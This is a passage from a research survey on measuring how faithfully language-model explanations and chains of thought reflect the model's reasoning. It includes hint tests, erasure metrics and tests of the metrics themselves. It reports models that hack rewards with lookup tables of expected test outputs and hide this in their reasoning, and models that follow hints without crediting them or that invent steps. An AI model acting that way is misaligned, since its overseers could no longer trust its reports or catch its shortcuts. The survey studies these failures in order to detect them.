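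They measure sufficiency as the entropy $H_q(A\mid C)$, the uncertainty that a separate model $q$ has about the answer after reading only the chain. For the other two, they block the connections through which the answer reads the prompt or the chain, and compare the answer probabilities before and after:

$$\text{completeness gap}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid C)\big)$$

$$\text{necessity}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid P)\big)$$

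The first divergence should be small and the second large. They closely resemble ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but use KL divergence instead of a fall in probability. Blocking connections also leaves the text intact. But the model has already read the prompt by the time it writes the chain, so its internal representation of the chain can contain information about the prompt that the words do not express, a problem that attention weights also had.

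Jia and colleagues found both divergences unreliable. The necessity score ranked two models in the opposite order from a measure of how openly their chains acknowledged a hint, and the completeness gap was distorted when a model was nearly certain of its answer. They came to prefer gradient scores, which compare the answer's sensitivity to the words of the prompt with its sensitivity to the words of the chain.

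They also used the idea in training. They trained small Gemma 3 models to repair faulty code, rewarding them for passing a visible set of tests. The models soon passed nearly all of these but only about 32% of the hidden tests, partly because they wrote lookup tables of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the models almost never mentioned this in their chains. When only the chain contributed directly to the training update, they still cheated but disclosed it in their chains far more often.

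Papers in this area use "sufficiency" for different quantities, and a low value doesn't always mean the same thing.

| Source | What "sufficiency" measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| ERASER | Fall in the predicted class's probability when the model reads only the rationale | Lower |
| Carton and colleagues | One minus that fall | Higher |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Share of single reasoning sentences that recover the answer | Lower |
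| Jia and colleagues | Another model's uncertainty about the answer after reading the chain | Lower |

A low sufficiency score is good in ERASER because it means the rationale was enough to support the prediction, but for Basu and Chakraborty it is good because it means no single sentence was enough. Suppose a model labels a review negative and gives one honest reason, that the reviewer found the film horrendous. That reason would score well in ERASER because it is enough by itself, but the SLRC score would be 0.

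### Do the scores improve together?

Sun and colleagues tested whether training a model to do better on one score also improves its other scores. For each question, they sampled several chains, scored them with one test, and trained the model on the most faithful chain. Some runs also used the least faithful chain as a contrast. They used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on OpenBookQA and LogiQA. Four of their scores adapted Lanham and colleagues' tests to use changes in probability. A fifth compared the input words that mattered to the chain with those that mattered to the answer. These five are "contextual" because they work on the text, and the unlearning score is "parametric" because it changes the model's weights.

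Training on a contextual score usually raised the unlearning score (in 40 of 48 set-ups), and training on the unlearning score usually raised contextual scores (in 47 of 55). The gains varied a lot in size. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler test gave 83% of the improvement that came from training directly on the unlearning score, while training on added mistakes gave much less.

Lanham and colleagues' four tests agreed less well with one another. Training on one test improved the score on another in 96 of 144 cases, compared with 72 expected by chance. Training on the added-mistakes test worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. This is probably because a model does well on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same when the chain changes, but does well on the other three tests if its answer changes. A model trained to react to every change in its chain may also react to harmless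 rewording.

It is also hard to tell what has improved when a score rises. A chain could score better on early answering by leaving the decisive fact until its last sentence, which would make the early sentences less useful without making the account more accurate. Sun and colleagues examined the chains that changed most. Those that gained on contextual scores mostly had answers that fitted their reasoning better, while those that gained on the unlearning score were sometimes more explicit about the relevant fact and sometimes looked much the same. The two groups hardly overlapped, which suggests that the two kinds of score measure different things even though they tend to rise together.

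Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look beyond the final answer to how every step depends on earlier ones. They first work out which earlier steps a given step logically needs, then measure how much the model's probability for that step depends on everything else it has written. For step $A_i$, question $q$ and supporting steps $\sigma(A_i)$, the unexplained dependence is the mutual information

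$$I\big(A_i;\;A_{<i}\setminus\sigma(A_i)\;\big|\;q,\sigma(A_i)\big),$$

which is 0 if the other earlier steps make no difference once the model has read the supporting ones. Added up over all the steps and the answer, and divided by the total dependence on earlier steps, this gives a chain's unfaithfulness. Suppose step 1 finds a train's speed, step 2 remarks that textbook answers are usually round numbers, and step 3 calculates the distance as 120 km, supposedly from the speed. If step 2 made "120" more likely, the model relied on something that the calculation doesn't show.

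On mathematical and multi-step questions, chains with higher unfaithfulness came with greater uncertainty about the answer, but the link with correctness was weak or inconsistent. The score is therefore less open to Bentham and colleagues' objection that faithfulness metrics actually measure accuracy. However, a sentence also depends on the wording, notation and layout of earlier sentences, so some of what the score counts as hidden reasoning may only be consistent style.

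## Must a faithful chain of thought mention the hint that changed the answer?

Damaging a chain of thought can show whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the chain omits something else that affected the answer. Researchers look for such omissions with hint tests. They add a cue that points to one answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain cites the professor's opinion as a reason.

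The logic is that of the counterfactual edit, with a planted cue in place of a random word. A random adjective can change an answer for obscure reasons, but the professor's opinion favours one option, so a switch to that option is easy to interpret. It is also something people would normally mention if it had swayed them. *A Removal Based Approach* defines the score for a hint pointing to answer $h$. In symbols, with $a_u$ and $a_h$ for the model's answers without and with the hint, and $E_h$ for its explanation when it sees the hint, the score is

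$$\text{mention rate}=\Pr\big(E_h\text{ credits the hint}\;\big|\;a_u\ne h,\;a_h=h\big).$$

### From answer positions to six kinds of hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used an early form of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought, and when it led them to a wrong answer, they argued for it in detail.

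Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used six kinds of hint, which Young (2026) lists in *Lie to Me*: sycophancy (someone's opinion), consistency (an answer the model supposedly gave earlier), a visual pattern, metadata, a way to exploit the grader, and unethically obtained information. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

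They also adjusted the rates for chance. An unsure model may answer differently on different runs and sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance, in which case it would be false for the chain to credit the hint. They estimated the number of chance switches from how often the model switched to unhinted options. In an invented test of 100 four-option questions, a model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to one of the other two new options 10 times. Chance accounts for about 5 switches per option, so the hint caused about 25 of the 30. If 10 chains credit the hint, the raw rate is 10/30, or 33%, and the adjusted rate is 10/25, or 40%.

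*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, limits chance matches by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. Its evaluation includes only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and every hint points to a wrong answer.

### The case that an omission is unfaithful

Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to be sound, to affect the answer, and to be complete, disclosing all the relevant causes of the answer. A chain that omits a decisive hint is incomplete, and it may also contain false reasoning. They describe a model answering a trigonometry problem that included the added hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote several steps ending in 4, some of them invented. An analysis of its internal computation suggested that the hint had produced the answer and the written steps had contributed little.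 Someone checking the steps might find the bad arithmetic but would not learn that the hint led to the answer.

Some researchers suspect that unfaithfulness is built into the way language models compute, because many parts of the network work in parallel while a chain of thought presents steps in sequence. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, researchers found that it combined something like a lookup table for approximate sums with other features for addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying, and did not mention the lookup.

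This matters because people use chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 244 treated the chains as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

Their standard is less strict than it sounds, because they accept that a chain of thought can leave out much of the internal computation and still give enough insight. But they don't accept leaving out a relevant cause, and a hint is hard to dismiss as a detail when the test counts only the questions where the hint changed the answer.

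### The case that it is only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that any chain compresses what the model did, so it may omit a factor and still be accurate about the ones it includes. To test this, they used three cues: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in XML metadata, and black squares that marked the correct options in solved examples and the suggested option in the question. With three small models, roughly 80% or more of the chains for switched answers did not credit the cue.

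They then ran the filler test on those chains, with the hint still in the question. A chain passes if replacing it with dots changes the answer. These are the results for three of their five models on 500 OpenBookQA questions:

| Model | Cue | Switched to hinted answer | Did not credit the cue | Of those, passed the filler test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Professor | 292 | 233 | 34 (15%) |
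| | Metadata | 488 | 484 | 39 (8%) |
| | Black squares | 27 | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Professor | 174 | 120 | 15 (13%) |
| | Metadata | 488 | 471 | 1 (0.2%) |
| | Black squares | 6 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Qwen3 32B | Professor | 84 | 55 | 31 (56%) |
| | Metadata | 156 | 147 | 36 of 146 usable (25%) |
| | Black squares | 65 | 65 | 47 (72%) |

Over the whole table, 222 of 1,607 chains passed, or about 14%. Zaman and Srivastava emphasise that more than half pass in some settings, but the highest rates come from black-square hints, which rarely changed an answer. Metadata hints changed nearly all the answers of two models, and few of the resulting chains passed.

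More chains passed the unlearning test, in which the model is made to forget one step at a time. Across all datasets and cues, 304 of the 400 testable chains (76%) passed for Llama 3.2 3B, and 809 of 3,155 (26%) passed for Gemma 3 4B.

Neither test can show that the chain gives the real reason for the answer. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a hint led a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed. The model may well have relied on this bad argument, but a reader can't tell from the argument that the hint prompted it.

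Their causal mediation analysis addresses this directly by splitting the effect of the hint in two. Let $x$ and $x_h$ be the question without and with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the chains the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect}=\mathbb E\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big]$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=\mathbb E\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big].$$

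Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 when it is given neither the hint nor the chain of thought the hint led to. Adding only the hint raises the probability to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Supplying only that chain, without the hint, raises it to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.50. Most of the hint's influence would then pass through the text of the chain, even if the chain never mentions the hint.

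With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every dataset, so the chains carried some of the hint's effect on the answer. With metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, as one would expect when the model can simply copy the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a finer test that resamples the model's reasoning from different points in the chain. This could show whether a hint causes one obviously bad step or a slight bias that builds up over many.

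The evidence supports Zaman and Srivastava's narrower claim that failing to mention the hint doesn't prove the written steps were useless. It is weaker evidence that the omission was harmless. If a professor's opinion leads a model to argue for B, the argument may have produced the answer, but a reader who isn't told about the opinion doesn't know why the model argued for B rather than C.

### Could the model have mentioned the hint?

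If omissions come from compression, a model with more chances to explain itself should sometimes mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question and calculated the probability that at least one of $k$ chains credits the hint, among those that reach the hinted answer. If $c$ of $n$ such chains credit it, that probability is

$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

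averaged over questions. With the professor's opinion and $k=16$, it was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and below 0.5 for the other two small models. It hardly rose with $k$ for the other two cues.

This is weak evidence for compression because the score must rise with $k$ whenever some chains mention the hint. If a model randomly mentions it in 10% of chains, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentions it is about 81%. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance is about 3%. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random mentions would produce similar growth for all three cues, but different starting rates alone can produce both a steep curve and a nearly flat one. Users also normally read one chain rather than the best of 16.

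The researchers sampled more chains without making each one longer, so the results also don't show that the models left out the hint for lack of space. In Chen, Benton and colleagues' experiments, the chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

A training experiment suggests that some omissions are avoidable. Jia and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time, so the model could get about that share of the answers right by copying. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the answers came to depend more on the hint directly and less on the chain. Four changes to training, including restricting the training signal to the chain, made the model mention the hint far more often. Tests with altered hints indicated that more of the hint's influence now passed through the chain, so the mentions weren't merely added text.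 In this experiment, training determined whether the chain included a large influence, though compression may still explain why chains omit many small ones.

### What counts as a mention?

A language model usually judges whether a chain credits the hint, because a chain may repeat the hint only to reject it. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge against 100 chains they had labelled by hand. It agreed with their labels on 80% of the chains, but only 36% of the chains it marked as crediting the hint actually did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that credited the hint. They repeated their filler and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

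The definition of a mention causes a larger problem. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which hints had changed the answers of 12 open-weight models. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then passed any chain without a match to a panel of three language models. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

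| Kind of hint | Text patterns (%) | Patterns and panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 96.8 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Consistency | 67.9 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Metadata | 59.8 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Unethical information | 87.7 | 88.4 | 79.4 |
| Exploiting the grader | 79.8 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| All | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

For sycophancy, the patterns-and-panel classifier credited 883 chains that Sonnet did not, while Sonnet credited only 2 that the patterns-and-panel classifier did not. The ranking of models also depended on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with patterns and panel but seventh with Sonnet, and OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

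Many of the disagreements concern chains that mention the professor's suggestion of B and then continue, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The pattern search counts such a chain as faithful because it names the professor. Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the chain presents the answer as the model's own conclusion. Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems better here. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is misleading. Sonnet could also be too lenient. It counted a reference to the "expected format" as acknowledging a metadata hint, though the phrase could mean many other things. Young had no human labels to check the three methods against.

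Published figures for one model therefore vary widely. DeepSeek-R1 mentions hints 39% of the time in Chen, Benton and colleagues' study, and 59% in a study by Chua and Evans (2025) that Barez and colleagues cite. Young found 74.8% using Sonnet as the classifier and 94.8% using patterns and a panel. The questions, hints and model versions also differed between studies, so the classifier can't account for the whole range, but Young's two figures differ by 20 points on identical chains. The rate also depends on which text the researchers read. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers shown after it.

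### When training changes the mentions

A mention rate depends on both how often a hint changes the answer and how often the model credits the hint, so one can raise the rate without making the model more likely to credit hints. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves this with a wrapper around an ordinary model. If the explanation doesn't credit the hint, the wrapper deletes the hint and runs the model again. The answer then returns to what it was without the hint, so the case drops out of the calculation. Only cases with credited hints remain, so the score is 1, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the check for credit makes no mistakes. Unlike Hsia and colleagues' wrapper for erasure scores, this one makes a real improvement, because the final answer no longer depends on an uncredited hint. However, the underlying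 model is no more likely to credit hints than before.

Young reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Google reported a related case in October 2026 in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, whose figures are quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. It looked for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task. During training, the frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, while solution features associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning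 was no longer visible to the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions.

Searching only the reasoning for signs of hacking would have made the model seem to be improving, but Google could tell otherwise because it had evidence of hacking from the solutions themselves. Any score based on mentions needs such evidence, and a hint test provides it only for the cues that researchers plant. Cheah and colleagues found that training models to disclose one kind of insertion mostly didn't carry over to another, so a high mention rate for planted hints is weak evidence that a model would disclose an influence nobody thought to test. The rate can also go out of date if later training penalises what the model writes in its reasoning.

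## How can a faithfulness metric itself be tested?

Researchers can test a faithfulness metric on two explanations of the same prediction, one known to be more faithful than the other. The metric passes if it gives the more faithful explanation the better score. Since people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, researchers at first used random word scores as the less faithful one. Later they built the reasons for predictions into the models, so they knew what those reasons were.

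### Real word scores against random ones

Chan and colleagues began with an example in which two metrics disagree. They used four methods to score the words of a film review sentence, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", then ranked the methods by each metric. LIME ranked last and leave-one-out first on sufficiency. These two methods swapped places on a decision-flip metric, which measures the share of words that must be deleted, most important first, before the predicted class changes.

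To find out which metrics to trust, they defined diagnosticity, the probability that a metric $F$ prefers explanation $u$ to explanation $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful:

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v).$$

They estimated it as follows:

1. Pick a text at random, and pick one of six ways of scoring its words (LIME, leave-one-out, and two versions each of gradients and integrated gradients).
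2. Score the words with that method, then make a rival explanation by giving every word a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Check whether the metric prefers the method's scores to the random ones.

They did this 8,000 times for each combination of dataset and classifier. The classifiers were BERT and a convolutional network (CNN), a simpler model that looks at short sequences of words. The table gives diagnosticity in percent and the average number of classifier runs needed per explanation.

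| Metric | BERT: SST | BERT: IMDb | BERT: AG News | CNN: SST | CNN: IMDb | CNN: AG News | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 71.4 | 73.5 | 81.7 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 5 |
| Monotonicity (does the probability rise as more important words return?) | 75.9 | 75.8 | 68.3 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 87 |
| Correlation (do higher-scoring words cause larger falls?) | 65.5 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 87 |
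| Decision flip, share of words | 65.2 | 72.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 70.7 | 57.6 | 39 |
| Decision flip, top word only | 14.8 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 1 |

Comprehensiveness had the best average for both classifiers and sufficiency the second best, so Chan and colleagues recommend these two metrics. Monotonicity came close but takes far more computation. The top-word test scored much worse than a coin toss, mostly because ties were counted as failures. Deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually get the same score.

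Researchers need metrics to compare real methods with one another, which is harder than telling a method's scores from random ones. In the cop story example, both metrics might well rate every method above random scores and still rank the methods in opposite orders. Even on the easier test, comprehensiveness rated the random scores higher about a quarter of the time. Nobody can say whether the metric was wrong in those cases or the method's explanation was no better than chance.

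Chan and colleagues prove that their estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest chance that the random explanation in a pair is as good as the other one. They assume that $\varepsilon$ is small but don't measure it. If it were even 2%, each estimate could be off by almost 2 points, so the proof would not guarantee comprehensiveness's lead of 3.4 points over monotonicity on BERT. Two of the six scoring methods work by deleting words, and Ju and colleagues found that erasure metrics favour such methods. This may have helped comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are erasure metrics.

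Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, used diagnosticity to test an improvement to comprehensiveness and sufficiency called soft erasure. Ordinary comprehensiveness treats all the words in a rationale alike, so two methods that both pick "like" and "movie" get the same score even if they disagree about which matters more. With soft erasure, the amount removed from each word depends on its importance. For a word with an importance of 0.8, soft comprehensiveness sets each number in the word's vector to zero with probability 0.8, and soft sufficiency keeps each number with probability 0.8.

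Over four datasets and five scoring methods, soft erasure raised the average diagnosticity of comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529, and that of sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462. Even the better version of sufficiency rated the real scores as more faithful less than half the time. Chan and colleagues reported far higher figures for nearly the same metrics. One possible reason is that none of the five scoring methods deletes words. Another is that Zhao and Aletras count negative values as zero, which produces more ties. A metric's diagnosticity thus depends a good deal on which explanations researchers use to test it.

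### Planting the reason

Chan and colleagues hoped that later work would use models simple enough for the faithful explanation to be known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept ordinary classifiers and planted the reason in the training data. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up words, and set the labels according to those words. The made-up words appear nowhere else in the original data, so nothing there contradicts the rule. There were three kinds of shortcut:

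- **Single word:** #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1.
- **Word in context:** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another made-up word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the class depends on whether #0 or #1 comes first.

The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. Two checks showed that the classifiers used the shortcuts. Classifiers trained on the mixed data correctly labeled at least 99.7% of new texts whose labels followed the shortcut, while classifiers trained on the original data did no better than chance (50%). Since the other words in those texts did not help, a faithful method should rank the planted words at the top.

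The table shows what share of the top-ranked words were planted, for long IMDb film reviews. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
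| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No method was best for both classifiers. Small details of a method also had a large effect. Gradient methods produce a vector for each word, and averaging its entries instead of taking its length cut the precision for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.

This experiment tested ways of scoring words, but its results can also be used to test metrics. For these BERT classifiers, a sound metric should rank the length of the gradient above gradient × input, and probably above LIME too. In most of ERASER's comparisons, however, LIME did better than gradients on comprehensiveness. The two results don't contradict each other, because ERASER used different classifiers and its texts had no planted words. But they do suggest that a method with a good comprehensiveness score may still fail to find a shortcut.

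The test covers only the kind of reason the researchers planted. A made-up word that determines the label is an unusually clear reason, whereas the evidence in a real review is usually spread over many words. Bastings and colleagues also used only English texts with two classes and a single training run for each result.

### Is it faithfulness or self-consistency?

Random word scores have no good equivalent for written explanations, because random text is not an explanation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank) therefore compares the existing tests by running them on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 items per task. The table shows the percentage of explanations that each test counted as faithful on e-SNLI.

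| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Hints | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 100 |

GPT-2, an old and weak model, hardly ever changed its answer in the chain-of-thought tests. It scored 100% on tests that count an unchanged answer as faithful and 0% on tests that count a changed answer as faithful. Llama 2 7B's results ranged from 1% to 65%.

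Parcalabescu and Frank raise a more basic objection. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model, but each of these tests changes some text and checks whether the model's outputs are still consistent with each other. They call this property self-consistency and consider it necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model might use different parts of its network to produce its answers and its explanations and still learn to make them match. They conclude that no test can determine whether an explanation is faithful without examining the model's internals. Even then, it isn't clear how much the two processes could differ before an explanation stopped being faithful.

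Self-consistency may also be unnecessary for faithfulness, because a model that reasons badly can contradict itself even when it reports its reasoning accurately.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the input that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, which measure a word's contribution as its average effect on the output over many combinations of the other words. If $\phi_j$ is the Shapley value of input word $j$ for one piece of output, its share is

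$$r_j=\frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}.$$

The method averages these shares over all the pieces of the explanation, then calculates the cosine similarity between these averages and the shares for the answer. The score is 1 if the two patterns match exactly and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the words "hamburger", "friends" and "trying" have shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the answer, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the explanation. The CC-SHAP score is only about 0.56, because the answer relied mainly on "friends" and the explanation mainly on "hamburger".

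On e-SNLI and two of the other tasks, CC-SHAP scores ranged only from −0.21 to 0.35. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than the untuned versions, and model size made no clear difference. Of the other tests, CC-SHAP agreed most often with counterfactual edits. It varied much less between runs than those tests, whose results change whenever the model writes a different explanation, but it takes about four minutes per example. The highest score, 0.35, went to GPT-2's chains of thought on ComVE, a choice between two sentences that GPT-2 got right 49% of the time, so a model can score high while guessing. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP, like the other tests, measures self-consistency, though they believe it gets closer to the model's workings.

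Agreement between tests would not answer their objection, because the tests could be wrong about the same chains of thought. Sun and colleagues report that roughly 95% of the chains judged faithful by a test that makes the model forget a step were also judged faithful by text-based tests.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat self-consistency as a goal in its own right. They point out that developers normally train and judge a model on one answer at a time, while many failures show up only across several answers. For example, a flattering answer may look reasonable until one sees that the model gives a different answer to a user with the opposite opinion. They propose training on sets of related inputs, with a function that gives 0 when the answers are consistent and −1 otherwise. They count chain-of-thought faithfulness as one case of self-consistency. If the chain calls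 some factor decisive, changing that factor should change the answer in the way the chain implies.

Developers can train a model for consistency by changing either its explanations or its answers. Take the model that answers "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" but explains that nobody can sleep and walk a dog at the same time. Developers could train it to mention the word, or train its answers to fit its explanation, so that it accepts that a man snoring in bed is sleeping. The second approach would make the explanation a better guide to the model, which is a strong argument for it if users want to predict what the model will do.

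It is less useful to users who want to know how the model reached an answer. Pres and colleagues accept that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty, since a model could follow a deceptive policy consistently. A model could also score well by being so cautious that it never says anything that could be contradicted.

### Changing what a model knows

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) presents Causal Diagnosticity, a way to check metrics for written explanations against a known correct result. It uses two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons.

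For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", the researchers edit one copy of a model to encode Berlin as the capital and another to encode London. Both copies should answer "No". The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the Berlin model but not to the London model, so a metric applied to the Berlin model should score it above the explanation naming London. The metric gets 1 point if it does, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, so random scoring would average 0.5.

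Suppose the Berlin model gives "No" a probability of 0.95 after the Berlin explanation, 0.85 after the London one, and 0.80 when dots replace either. The filler test scores the explanations 0.15 and 0.05 and earns the point. Because the two explanations have the same number of letters, the rows of dots are identical, and the result depends only on which explanation makes the model more confident in "No".

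The researchers tested metrics on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting the objects in a list that belong to a category, and answering questions that need several steps. In the main experiments, they made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves to fit the edits. Each cell gives the score for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B.

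| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
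| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

The filler-token test did best overall and was the only metric significantly above chance on every task with both models. Simulatability stayed at 0.50 because it gives whole-number scores, which are nearly always tied. The chain-of-thought tests did better when they measured changes in probability. For Qwen on the fact-checking task, the filler-token test scored 0.50 when it recorded only whether the answer changed and 0.83 when it used probabilities.

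The researchers also checked whether the edits had worked by measuring how often the faithful explanation was less surprising to the edited model than the unfaithful one. This happened nearly every time for facts but less than half the time for analogies, probably because the models had already learned the capital cities well. Zaman and Srivastava therefore call the analogy results unreliable, including CC-SHAP's 0.94.

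The filler test's lead does not hold in every setting. When Qwen wrote the explanations itself, the filler test scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on all four tasks, and paraphrasing scored highest. The models' own explanations often failed to mention the edited facts, which made the pairs less clear-cut, but explanations from models are what people want to evaluate. When the researchers edited Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, the filler test's score on facts fell from 0.83 to 0.50, although those edits also succeeded less often. Results showed no consistent trend as Qwen models got larger.

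In an earlier preprint of the same paper, Zaman and Srivastava reached a more negative conclusion, finding that the metrics often did no better than chance and that paraphrasing was the most reliable. The preprint counted ties as failures, which explains why simulatability scored close to zero, but probably not why the filler test's score for Gemma on facts was 0.28 in the preprint and 0.89 in the published version. The published paper notes that results depend heavily on whether a metric counts only falls in probability or any change, which may account for some of the difference. A small choice in how to compute a metric can therefore reverse the conclusion about how well it works.

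Causal Diagnosticity also can't test every metric. It uses explanations supplied from outside the model, so it doesn't work for counterfactual edits or hint tests, where the model has to write a new explanation after each change to the input. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, other researchers have had experts mark chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful, or have designed tasks where the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. The thesis describes these checks as important, but says that what counts as a faithful explanation in them is still tied to particular tasks.

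## Which rules of rationale evaluation did chain-of-thought work drop?

When researchers have experts mark chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful, they break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using human judgement. Work on chains of thought has also loosened three other practices from the older literature: separating faithfulness from correctness, comparing rationales of equal length, and assuming that a model gives the same output for the same input. Some researchers now measure monitorability instead of faithfulness, meaning whether an overseer can predict or catch a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning.

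### Experts and model judges

The old objection was that people who read an explanation can report only whether it convinces them. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, but argue that unfaithful chains leave visible traces. They collected over 1,000 chains from four models on 378 questions about logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled the chains separately and discussed the ones they disagreed on or felt unsure about. They then checked each other's labels and discarded any chain they still couldn't agree on. Their final agreement (Cohen's κ) was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the domain.

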